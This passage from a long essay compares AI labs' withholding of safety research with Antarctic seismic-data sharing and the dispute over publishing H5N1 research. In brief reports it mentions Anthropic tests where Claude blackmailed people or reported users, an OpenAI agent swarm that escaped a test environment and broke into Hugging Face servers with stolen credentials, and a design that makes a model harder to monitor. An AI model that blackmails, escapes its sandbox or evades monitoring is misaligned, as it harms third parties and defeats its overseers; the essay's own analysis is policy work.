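In the comments, one reader objected that customers have little reason to reward a lab for reducing existential risk. A company that buys an AI model bears only a tiny share of the harm from a global catastrophe, so it will pay for fewer everyday failures but not for a slightly safer world. The writer replied that the two overlap, because a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own purposes both runs up the customer's bill and is a warning of something worse, and the reader agreed. On this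 view, a lab gains from withholding safety research only if the research also prevents everyday failures, which is close to what makes a finding relevant to capabilities.

Another commenter pointed to the hostile press that followed when Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people or reported users to the authorities. Others argued over whether Anthropic had presented reporting users as a desirable feature, and one quoted Anthropic's description of such behaviour as "concerning extremes". The r in the sharer's sum includes the effect on the lab's reputation, and the episode suggests that r can be negative even when a competitor learns nothing useful.

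### When one paper is both

Before joining Anthropic, Carlini believed the company's approach was to publish safety research but not how it trains its best models or designs its products. Carlini had spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, from co-founders to junior researchers, and came away believing they thought safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. Carlini also acknowledged that some of the assurances may have been special, and advised against ever trusting a company completely.

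*On closed-door AI safety research* reports similar accounts from two Anthropic researchers. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt the company commercially, but that it didn't publish everything. The other said later that researchers were generally free to publish, and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it.

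A rule that separates safety from capability is easy to apply to a paper on attacking safeguards, but unclear for a training method that makes a model both safer and more useful. The writer's impression was that Anthropic decides such cases one at a time, weighing a paper's benefits against the risk of misuse and the commercial cost, and favoring publication.

Giving extra weight to the benefits of sharing changes a lab's decision only if the weight is large enough. In the invented example from the start, sharing the training recipe brings the lab $150 million in benefits and costs it a lead worth $500 million. The lab would publish only if it counted the benefits at more than three times their value, so doubling their weight would not be enough.

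One commenter on the post thought this problem might affect a large part of the labs' safety research. Much of that research is on scalable oversight, which is quite useful for capabilities, so labs probably don't want to publish it by default. The writer had no good solution, but suggested that a trusted intermediary could judge which details were safe to share. A law could instead require labs to publish safety research, but the writer worried that labs would then relabel it as capability research or do less of it.

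### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff also share safety research by talking to people outside the company, and in October 2026 a dispute broke out at OpenAI over how they may do so. The dispute followed an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

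On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and a programme manager on its safety team, Jasmine Wang. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. The two men had led work on the 2025 paper in which researchers from rival labs argued for keeping models' reasoning readable.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not say what they were or link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company's 9 October statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies".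 OpenAI also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers described a different reason for each person. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. They said she then accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes.

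Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three denied leaking the information behind a September article about a technique that might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

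The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI said they were. Korbak and colleagues replied that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still working out its policies during it. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a clear rule about confidential information without having decided how much an outside investigator may see. OpenAI has not released the details that would settle this.

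Korbak's dismissal is weak evidence about whether labs share with rivals, because he was dealing with an evaluator rather than a competitor. Balesni's work is more relevant. Companies can compare scores for how well a monitor follows a model's reasoning without revealing much, but agreeing on limits for particular model designs is hard without discussing the designs, which are among a lab's most valuable secrets. The work could therefore have conflicted with OpenAI's confidentiality rules even if everyone involved supported it.

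The dismissals may discourage sharing whichever account is correct. Wang thought remaining staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. Employees who are unsure what the rules allow are also likely to share less than they could. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. It also asked the company to keep chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

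### Telling the motives apart

Labs may withhold safety research because they fear competition, embarrassment, lawsuits or misuse. Only fear of competition makes a lab less willing to share a safety method because the method also improves capabilities. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask who the lab would still share the research with.

| Motive | Example | Who could still learn of it |
|---|---|---|
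| Competition | DeepMind's six-month wait for "strategic" papers | Evaluators and regulators at once, rivals when the lead has gone |
| Embarrassment | Comparisons in which Gemini did badly | Evaluators in confidence, the public once the lab has fixed the problem |
| Legal risk | A record that a company knew of a defect | Hardly anyone, at least in writing |
| Misuse | A working method for getting past a released model's safeguards | Rivals and evaluators in confidence |

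Legal risk is the explanation with the least support in these accounts, apart from Carlini's remark about papers that read like legal documents. A case from the car industry shows why it could matter. General Motors knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car's engine while it was moving, but took about ten years to recall the 2.5 million affected vehicles. In 2015 it forfeited $900 million under an agreement with the US Justice Department. A lawyer might conclude that companies should avoid writing down what they know, but General Motors would have done better to act on the information.

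There is good evidence that competition led DeepMind to delay or withhold capability papers, but for safety papers the evidence is mostly plausible incentives and a parallel with self-driving cars. Labs may also have several motives at once. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4 and when it hid o1's reasoning. If a lab says it is withholding a finding to prevent misuse but won't share it with rivals in confidence, it is probably also protecting its lead or its reputation.

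## The Antarctic minerals convention and the sharing of seismic data

In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve countries agreed under Article III to exchange the results of their science in Antarctica and make them freely available. They gave up little by doing so at first, because few people expected to make money from the results. In 1970, companies that search for oil with geophysical instruments asked about prospecting in the seas around the continent. Governments then had to consider what would happen to the sharing rule if some of the science turned out to be commercially valuable.

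Sharing was part of a larger bargain. Seven of the twelve countries claimed territory in Antarctica, three of the claims overlapped, and the other five countries recognised none of the claims. The treaty froze the claims, demilitarised the continent and opened every station to inspection by the other parties. Its negotiators also discussed minerals but decided it was too early to make rules about them, according to the introductory note to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*. Article III required countries to share results only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable" and set no deadline.

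Interest in minerals grew in 1973, when the drilling ship Glomar Challenger found methane and ethane in the Ross Sea. *The Antarctic Treaty System* (Rothwell, 1990) describes this as the first major evidence that Antarctica might have oil worth extracting. *Death of a Treaty* (Waller, 1989) cites one estimate of 45 billion barrels for the western continental shelf. In 1977 the treaty governments agreed not to explore for or extract minerals while they worked on rules.

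### Science that looked like prospecting

The agreement to hold off did not cover science, and much of the science looked just like prospecting. In a seismic survey, a ship sends pulses of sound into the seabed and records the echoes to produce a cross-section of the rock layers below. A geologist can use this picture to work out when ice sheets advanced and retreated, and an oil company can use the same picture to look for places where oil may have collected.

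When governments encouraged geological research in the 1970s, they recognised that some of it would use methods "virtually indistinguishable" from those of prospectors. In their view, science was different because the treaty required a country to give notice of an expedition beforehand and make the observations freely available afterwards.

This was a sensible way to draw the line, because anyone can check whether a country announced a survey and published the data. The obvious alternative was to ask why the country was doing the survey, but an inspector who boards a ship can't see intent. In *The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1989) thought that the difference between research and prospecting was largely a matter of intent, and added that in some countries the same organisations would do both.

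Publication was the weak point. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that countries had still not released the data from some past "research" surveys, which led others to wonder whether the surveys had really been commercial. Governments also disagreed about when they had to release data. Without a deadline, it was hard to tell whether a country that said it was still working on its results was hiding something.

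### A legal way to keep data private

The treaty governments finished the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities (CRAMRA) in Wellington in June 1988, after six years of negotiation. It divided mineral activity into prospecting, exploration and development. The last two needed permits and had to meet demanding environmental conditions. Prospecting, which included seismic surveys and drilling down to 25 metres, needed no permission. The prospector's sponsoring country only had to notify a new international commission nine months ahead, describing the area, the mineral, the methods and the likely effects on the environment.

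For the first time, the convention would also have given prospectors a right to keep data to themselves. The main provisions were these:

- **Article 16** kept free availability as the general rule for data from mineral activities, but let prospectors hold back commercially valuable data on the terms in Article 37. The commission would write separate rules for the later stages.
- **Article 37(10)** made clear that the required notices and reports did not have to disclose commercially valuable data.
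- **Article 37(11)** required the sponsoring country to make sure that the basic data went into an archive. It could release them at any time for scientific or environmental purposes, on its own conditions.
- **Article 37(12)** required release once the data had lost their commercial value, and in any case within ten years of the year of collection, unless the sponsoring country certified that they were still valuable. It then had to review the matter regularly and report the outcome.
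- **Article 37(13)** allowed the commission to regulate these certificates, including how long a country could go on extending the secrecy.

If a company had surveyed part of the Ross Sea in 1990 and found nothing, its sponsor would have had to ensure that the data were released by the end of 2000. If the company had found a promising formation, the sponsor could have certified that the data were still valuable and kept them private. Outsiders would therefore have seen the most promising surveys last, if at all. The release rule also excluded interpretations, so a company would never have had to publish its conclusions about where the oil was. Because governments could also be prospectors, a government might have certified the value of its own data.

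The negotiators allowed all this because prospecting, under Article 37(1), gave nobody a right to any minerals. A company could pay for a survey, find a good site and then lose it to a competitor that applied for the same area, so the data were all it got for its money. With a patent, by contrast, an inventor gets an exclusive right in return for publishing. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that oil companies could accept having no guaranteed claim, since they were used to prospecting without one, but that mining companies were less used to it.

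The convention thus let a prospector protect its lead over rivals for ten years or more, while Google DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers lasts six months.

The new category might have made science more open in one respect. A country that had been withholding data it called research would have had to choose between publishing them and admitting that the survey was prospecting. But the governments agreed to hold off from prospecting too until the convention entered into force, so any survey in the meantime had to count as science. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that this might lead to fewer surveys for a while, because a company that went ahead could lose its right to keep the data private.

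### How the convention collapsed

The convention could enter into force only if 16 of the 20 governments with voting rights under the treaty ratified it. The 16 had to include the United States, the Soviet Union and all seven countries with territorial claims, so any one of the claimants could block it. Rothwell explains that the claimants were essential because the committee regulating mining in any area had to include a country that claimed it. Without Australia, no lawful committee could be formed for the large area it claims.

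France was the first to object. In April 1989 its prime minister, Michel Rocard, said the convention's strict control of mining was only a pretence, though he still wanted to improve the convention rather than replace it. On 22 May the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign and would seek a ban on mining. That August he and Rocard jointly declared that mining was incompatible with protecting the Antarctic environment. New Zealand, which had signed the convention on the first possible day, set ratification aside in February 1990. In the end 19 countries signed and none ratified, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*.

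Waller, writing at the time, considered several causes and judged that environmental concern mattered most. Greenpeace wanted to make Antarctica a "world park". The explorer Jacques Cousteau collected a million signatures in France and then lobbied Hawke in Australia. Exxon's oil spill in Alaska that spring weakened the case for drilling in a colder and more remote sea. A coalition of environmental groups complained that the convention left words such as "adequate" and "significant" undefined, and that the commission could not overrule a committee that issued a bad permit.

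The one complaint about secrecy was that the regulatory committees that issued permits did not have to keep records of their meetings or reveal how they had discussed compliance. Unpublished seismic data had caused suspicion for years, but they play no part in Waller's account of the collapse. The convention failed because people came to think that mining itself was unacceptable, so it is not an example of a sharing agreement that broke down under commercial pressure.

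The convention's defenders thought a ban was unrealistic. Chris Beeby, the New Zealand official who had chaired the negotiations, pointed out that under the convention nobody could mine until every party agreed to open an area. He thought Australia was giving up a real prohibition for an "unachievable utopia". The United States and Britain also opposed the world park when the treaty governments met in October 1989.

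Beeby was wrong about what was achievable. Governments negotiated the Protocol on Environmental Protection, usually called the Madrid Protocol, in less than a year and adopted it on 4 October 1991. It came into force in January 1998, after every country with voting rights in 1991 had ratified it. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources "other than scientific research".

The mining ban has no end date, though the Australian Antarctic Program points out that it is often wrongly described as a 50-year ban. Until 2048, lifting it would take the agreement of every voting country. After that, any of them can ask for a review conference, but a change would still need ratification by three quarters of the voting countries, including all those that had a vote in 1991. A legal regime to control mining would also have to be in force first.

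The protocol added no new rules about data, but it had a large effect on them. It banned prospecting, so the right to keep prospecting data private never took effect. Any survey a country still wanted to run had to be scientific, and Article III required the country to share scientific results.

### A library with a delay built in

Article III set no deadline for sharing data, but the scientists who ran the surveys had meanwhile set one themselves. They met in Oslo in April 1991 and designed the Antarctic Seismic Data Library System, which the treaty governments endorsed later that year. It covers multichannel surveys, in which many receivers record the echoes at once. *Report on the workshop for the Antarctic Seismic Data Library System* (Cooper, Wardell and Childs, 2007) describes one purpose of the system as bringing these scientists into "full compliance" with Article III, which implies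 that they had not fully complied before.

*Advances through collaboration* (Wardell, Childs and Cooper, 2007) describes the original rules. For four years after a survey, only the people who collected the data could use them. They then had to deposit the data in the library, where for another four years other scientists could use them only in joint projects with the collectors. Eight years after the survey, the data became open to everyone.

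In the middle period, the collectors could insist on an offer of authorship and a copy of anything the work produced. Nobody could use the data commercially, or copy them without the collectors' consent. But the collectors were supposed to refuse a joint project only if it directly conflicted with research they were already doing.

These rules suit scientists better than oil companies. A scientist who shares data early risks losing the chance to publish first, but most of that chance is gone after a few years anyway. An oil company's potential loss doesn't shrink in the same way, because an oil field is worth as much in year nine as in year three.

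Scientists also benefited from sharing their data. Wardell and colleagues say the shared data helped scientists choose sites for several drilling projects, including two ocean expeditions that studied the history of the ice. They doubt that the projects could have happened so quickly without it. Sharing old surveys also means fewer new ones are needed, which saves money and exposes marine mammals to less noise.

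At a workshop in 2007, researchers asked whether the library could put deliberately degraded pictures of the restricted data online, so that they could plan projects and find partners. Most participants were in favour, but someone objected that people could misuse even those pictures, and the workshop put off the decision.

### Who handed over their data

By 2007 scientists had collected more than 325,000 kilometres of seismic data around Antarctica and submitted 214,400 kilometres, about two thirds, to the library. That share understates compliance, because some of the surveys were less than four years old and their data were not yet due. In a slightly later count, from August 2007, Cooper and colleagues reported that the library had received 223,000 of 332,000 kilometres, while 28,000 were not yet due and 81,000 were overdue. Countries had therefore submitted nearly three quarters of the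 data that were due.

The shares vary widely around the average. The table uses July 2006 figures from a poster by Wardell, Childs and colleagues (2007), *The Antarctic Seismic Data Library System for Cooperative Research (SDLS)*. The shares include data that the library had received but was still preparing for release.

| Country | Collected before 2002 (km) | Received by the library (km) | Share received |
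|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 48,980 | 48,980 | 100% |
| Australia | 28,652 | 28,652 | 100% |
| United States | 13,680 | 11,510 | 84% |
| Italy | 29,917 | 22,669 | 76% |
| Russia | 56,896 | 40,679 | 71% |
| France | 7,706 | 4,900 | 64% |
| Germany | 52,975 | 16,377 | 31% |
| Spain | 10,845 | 0 | 0% |

Oil organisations had the best record of sharing data, which suggests that commercial secrecy was not the main reason for withholding it. The Japan National Oil Corporation carried out all of Japan's surveys, and the library received all of the data. The French Petroleum Institute had surveyed 4,900 kilometres in 1982, and the library received all of that data as well. The data France still owed came from university scientists. Waller names both organisations among the four that had shown an interest in Antarctic oil.

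The regional pattern is similar. The Ross Sea, where Glomar Challenger found gas, had one of the most complete records, with less than 4 percent of its data overdue in August 2007. More than four fifths of the missing data came from the Weddell Sea and the Antarctic Peninsula.

Much of the delay seems to have been caused by a lack of money. The library received none from its parent body, the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR), and relied partly on fees from the national programmes that submitted data. At the 2007 workshop, a German institute said that it was raising the money to submit its overdue surveys, a British one was waiting for funds, and a Spanish scientist had applied for some. The library will also never get the results of two Soviet surveys from the early 1980s, a total of 1,620 kilometres, because the tapes have decayed and are unreadable.

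The sharer's calculation leaves out the cost of preparing data for others, which a lab or institute pays even when the data are worth nothing to a competitor. This cost is small compared with the value of an oil field, but it apparently delayed the sharing of tens of thousands of kilometres of seismic data for years.

SCAR issued stricter guidelines for the library in November 2022. Institutions should now submit basic details directly after a survey and the data within two years, though the data still become fully open only after eight years. Until then, scientists can arrange to view restricted data at one of the library's branches. SCAR now describes the collection as almost complete.

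It is less clear how binding the rules are. SCAR says institutions "must" submit their data, but USAP-DC, the American data centre for Antarctic research, says they "are requested" to. In 2007, when data were late, the library set a goal of collecting all of them by the end of the International Polar Year and published a list of the missing surveys.

### The Russian surveys

The question of intent came up again in the 2020s, when critics accused Russia of using seismic surveys to look for oil off Antarctica. Russia said the surveys were scientific. The Madrid Protocol doesn't settle such a dispute by itself, because Article 7 allows research, and ships do much the same work for research as for prospecting.

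Russia's earlier record is better than the accusation might suggest. By August 2007 the library held about 45,000 kilometres of Soviet and Russian data, more than from any other country except Japan. But much of this had come in late. Early in 2006 Russia submitted four surveys that were between six and ten years old, when the limit was four years. Lateness alone is poor evidence of a search for oil, since Germany was further behind and was short of money. But a country that wanted to hide something could also claim to be short of money.

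Checking whether a country met the two duties from the 1970s is a better test than arguing about its motives. A country that surveyed in early 2020 should have announced the expedition beforehand, submitted the data by early 2022 and let anyone use them from early 2028. If it did, other countries would eventually know as much about the seabed as it does. Refusing to submit the data would be a much worse sign than the survey itself.

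A country could publish its survey data and still be interested in oil. Japan's oil corporation presumably was when it started surveying in 1980, and it published everything. A government could also keep its conclusions private, since the library asks only for the processed data. But publication would make the survey a poor investment for a country that hoped to get ahead of others. The easier procedure for lifting the ban is not available before 2048, and by then data from the 2020s would have been public for more than a decade.

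### Did the ban protect openness?

Governments may have preserved scientific openness in Antarctica by removing the prospect of profit from mining. The best evidence for this is the contrast between two sets of rules. In 1988, when governments thought mining might happen, they agreed to let prospectors keep valuable data private for ten years or indefinitely. In 1991, when the same governments were ruling mining out, they endorsed a library that opened all its data after eight years, with no exception for valuable data. Wardell and colleagues add that surveys since the protocol have focused almost entirely on past climates and environments.

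The comparison isn't perfect. The 1988 rules applied to prospectors, while the library was for scientists, who already had a duty to publish. The scientists also designed the library six months before governments adopted the ban, although negotiations on it had begun. And the ban did not stop Japan's oil corporation from surveying every summer from 1991/92 to 1999/2000, covering another 22,400 kilometres. It handed over those data too, which suggests it no longer saw much advantage in keeping them to itself.

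A less flattering explanation for the ban is that governments gave up something worth very little. A 1979 report to the US Senate, which Waller quotes, concluded that deep water, ice, storms, transport and the short working season would make extraction prohibitively expensive. Rothwell found that expert opinion had hardly changed in the 1980s. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the absence of exploration largely to a lack of interest. On this view, c was already close to zero, and the data would have come out with or without a ban.

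Governments had reason to negotiate for six years even if the chance of finding profitable oil was small. They feared that a discovery without any rules in place would set the claimants against everyone else and wreck the treaty, so the length of the negotiations doesn't show that they thought the oil was valuable.

Governments could agree on a ban probably because the oil had little value. With the ban in place, a rise in that value would not immediately end the sharing. Anyone who found a field worth drilling could not lawfully drill it, and every country that had a vote in 1991 could block a change in the rules. No such discovery has tested the ban, so nobody knows whether it would hold. But countries that want to keep a sharing rule are better placed if they agree on it before a discovery than if they start negotiating afterward.

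AI labs can't copy the first half of this arrangement for methods that already earn them money, such as training on human feedback. The second half may be more useful. If labs agreed now on a deadline for publishing interpretability research, for example, they would be giving up something whose value none of them knows, as the Antarctic governments did in 1991. They would also need to specify when each result is due and who keeps the list of late ones, which Article III left unspecified for thirty years.

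## The fight over publishing dangerous virus research

The long dispute over publishing virus research has been about danger, whereas governments worried about sharing Antarctic data because it might be worth money. A finding that helps health officials recognise a threatening strain may also help someone make one, though few companies would pay for the finding.

In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox. The *Journal of Virology* published the paper in full, and most of the argument over that decision came afterwards. In 2003 a group of editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, declared that a paper's potential harm might sometimes outweigh its benefit to society. In such cases, they said, the authors should change the paper or the journal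 should not publish it. They left each journal to judge when the harm outweighed the benefit.

The United States soon set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to advise on such cases. In September 2005 the NSABB reviewed two papers on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. The board favoured open publication, according to its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), and both papers appeared in October 2005.

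### Two papers on bird flu

The board first asked for redaction in late 2011, for two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Each team had produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams' research.

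The board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The government passed this recommendation on to the journals on 20 December. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota with its own news service, called this step unprecedented in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). The NIH (2011) described the recommendations as non-binding. The editors agreed to consider redaction, but only if flu researchers and health officials who needed the full results could get them.

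That condition was reasonable, because a country with H5N1 in its poultry would want to know whether local viruses were changing in the same direction. It would learn from a redacted paper that there was reason to worry, but not what to look for. The government replied that it was working on a way to provide secure access.

In January 2012, leading flu researchers (36 by the board's count) declared a 60-day pause in this line of work, which they later extended to about a year. None of them fell far behind the others, because the main competing labs stopped together.

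The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to Geneva in February, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and editors from both journals. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that they unanimously agreed nobody could set up a redaction system quickly. Most preferred to publish everything after a delay. Paul Keim, who chaired the US board, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, did not support full publication. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, criticized the choice of participants. He told CIDRAP that how safe is safe enough is a question of values, which society should answer rather than experts "who have a horse in the race".

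### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Both authors had revised their papers by then, and the members received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature. They voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

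The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, partly because the altered viruses seemed less dangerous than the board had feared. They expected the results to help health officials assess strains in the wild and choose which vaccines to stockpile. They also worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information and cooperate less.

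The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would immediately help someone planning an attack. They doubted the benefits would come soon, because disease surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. And if wild viruses evolved differently from the ones in the laboratory, watching for the changes seen in the laboratory could distract people from more important ones.

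The vote depended on how much publication would raise the chance of an attack, which nobody could measure. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack with such a virus would kill ten million people. If publication raises the chance of an attack by one in a million, the expected deaths are ten, and slightly better surveillance could easily save more lives than that. If it raises the chance by one in a thousand, the expected deaths are 10,000. The board later acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

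One of the members, Michael Osterholm, accused the NIH of slanting the meeting's agenda and of "kicking the can down the road" on the larger policy questions. An NIH official replied that the members had received a draft of the agenda and that her staff could find no comments on it from Osterholm, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Osterholm is the director of CIDRAP, which published this account. Whether or not the agenda was slanted, the board's findings give the minority's reasons at length.

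The US government accepted the advice. Collins (2012), the NIH director, announced this in *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* and noted that the Dutch government was still doing its own review. European law requires a licence to export certain sensitive technology, and the Dutch government considered emailing Fouchier's manuscript to a journal in Washington an export. Fouchier argued that the law exempted basic research, but he applied under protest and received a licence in late April. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 without settling whether such papers need a licence.

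*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both papers included the details that the board had asked the journals six months earlier to leave out.

### Why redaction failed

Redaction requires removing part of a paper and having a way to share that part with the right people. An editor can remove the text in an afternoon, but the US government spent more than three months looking for a way to share it. When the board asked about this in March, officials said they had not yet identified a workable system.

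They had to decide who qualified, who would check those people, and what would happen to anyone who passed the details on. Many of the people with the best claim to the details worked for health ministries and laboratories in Asia and the Middle East, where the United States could neither vet them easily nor punish a leak. The board noted that many of the difficulties were legal. One, illustrated by the Dutch dispute, is that export rules generally exempt published information, so the part of a paper that a journal withholds may need a licence each time someone sends it across a border.

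Numbers were also against it. If each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking the details, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them leaks is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of recipients. With five recipients it is about 5 percent. With 100 it is 63 percent, and with 1,000 a leak is practically certain. A system generous enough to satisfy the journals might therefore not have kept the secret for long. The 1 percent is invented, but any similar figure leads to the same problem.

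The request also came late. Fouchier had described the results at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had read the manuscripts. Two teams had reached similar results at about the same time, so a third presumably could have too.

None of this means that the board had lost faith in the idea. All 18 voting members, including the six who wanted to withhold Fouchier's paper, agreed in March that there was a critical need for a way to share sensitive results with selected people. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, had said in February that such a mechanism should exist before the next case came up. But in its draft report that November, the board put the design of a mechanism outside its scope. It did offer a test for deciding when a flu finding might need restricting:

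- it involves a strain that could do substantial harm to people or animals;
- the harm could come soon;
- vaccines and other countermeasures are missing or inadequate;
- someone could misuse the finding with little further information and readily available skills.

The government therefore had a better idea of when to restrict a paper but still had no good way to do it. Without a middle option, it would again have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing in any future case.

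### From papers to grants

The board had also complained that it was brought in too late, and thought scientists and their funders should spot dual-use problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready to print. This suited the government, which had little power over journals but paid for much of the research. On the day the board began its March meeting, the government released a policy for reviewing the dual-use projects it funded, and later policies moved further toward early review.

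| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research of concern | Federal agencies review projects they fund on a list of dangerous agents |
| September 2014 | Matching policy for institutions | Universities screen their own projects |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | No new federal money for work that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| 2017 | Review framework for potential pandemic pathogens | An expert panel reviews risky projects before funding, and the pause ends |
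| May 2024 | Single policy to replace the earlier ones | Wider review, due to start on 6 May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" work stops until a new policy is ready |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Ban on funding the most dangerous work, outside review of borderline projects |

In this debate, gain-of-function research means work that makes a virus or other agent more harmful or more easily spread. The 2017 framework let some of it go ahead after review, and by early 2019 the government had cleared new work in both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories. The public learned of this from a journalist, because the review panel met in private and did not publish its reasons. Decisions about grants attracted far less scrutiny than the 2012 decision about publication, when everyone could read why 12 members wanted to publish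 and six did not.

The White House issued the executive order one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Universities had already prepared to follow the 2024 policy. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), but they missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

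The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. If a project only might have such a result, an independent body reviews it first. Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposals qualify, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of those declared harmless. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

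The new system was still being set up in late 2026. Agencies had until mid-October to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, while universities have until 16 January 2027 to form review committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system exists. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) likewise keeps flagged projects on hold until the NIH sets its own requirements.

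The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories of research are too broad and that shutting them down will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The society represents many of the people whose work is affected, but its objection about breadth is reasonable. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a change from a limited list of regulated pathogens to a judgement about consequences. A list misses new threats, but it lets researchers know which pathogens are regulated.

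Stopping work before it starts avoids the problem that defeated redaction, because there is no result to hide, but it also loses whatever the research would have taught. Nor can it prevent all unexpected results. The mousepox researchers did not set out to make a deadlier virus, so their project might have passed a review of its aims. Under the 2026 policy, a researcher who unexpectedly gets such a result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The policy mostly leaves the decision about what to publish to the journals, whose editors "could consider" stricter review than usual.

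The funding ban also doesn't cover privately funded research, although institutions that receive federal money have to report such work. The gap would be much wider in AI because frontier labs pay for most of their research themselves. A government that wanted to stop a project would need a law, since it would have no grant to withhold.

### Indonesia keeps its samples

Indonesia stopped sharing flu samples because of who could get the resulting vaccines, not because of bioterrorism. For more than fifty years, countries had sent samples to a network of WHO laboratories, which used them to track the virus and prepare vaccine strains. The network gave these strains to companies for free, and the companies sold the vaccines mostly to countries that could pay.

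By early 2007 Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country. Its government learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian sample, and realised that in a pandemic Indonesia would probably not be able to afford the vaccine, or even find it. The government stopped sending samples, and its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that a country owned the viruses found on its territory.

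Critics replied that Indonesia was putting the whole world at risk, including itself. They were right, but the sharer's sum explains why the appeal had so little effect. Indonesia's loss from a pandemic, H, would be very large. Sharing a sample would reduce that loss only if Indonesians got the resulting vaccine, so d, the protection that sharing provided, was small for Indonesia and large for Australia. Indonesia's return for sharing, r, was also small, and withholding samples was one of the few ways it could demand more.

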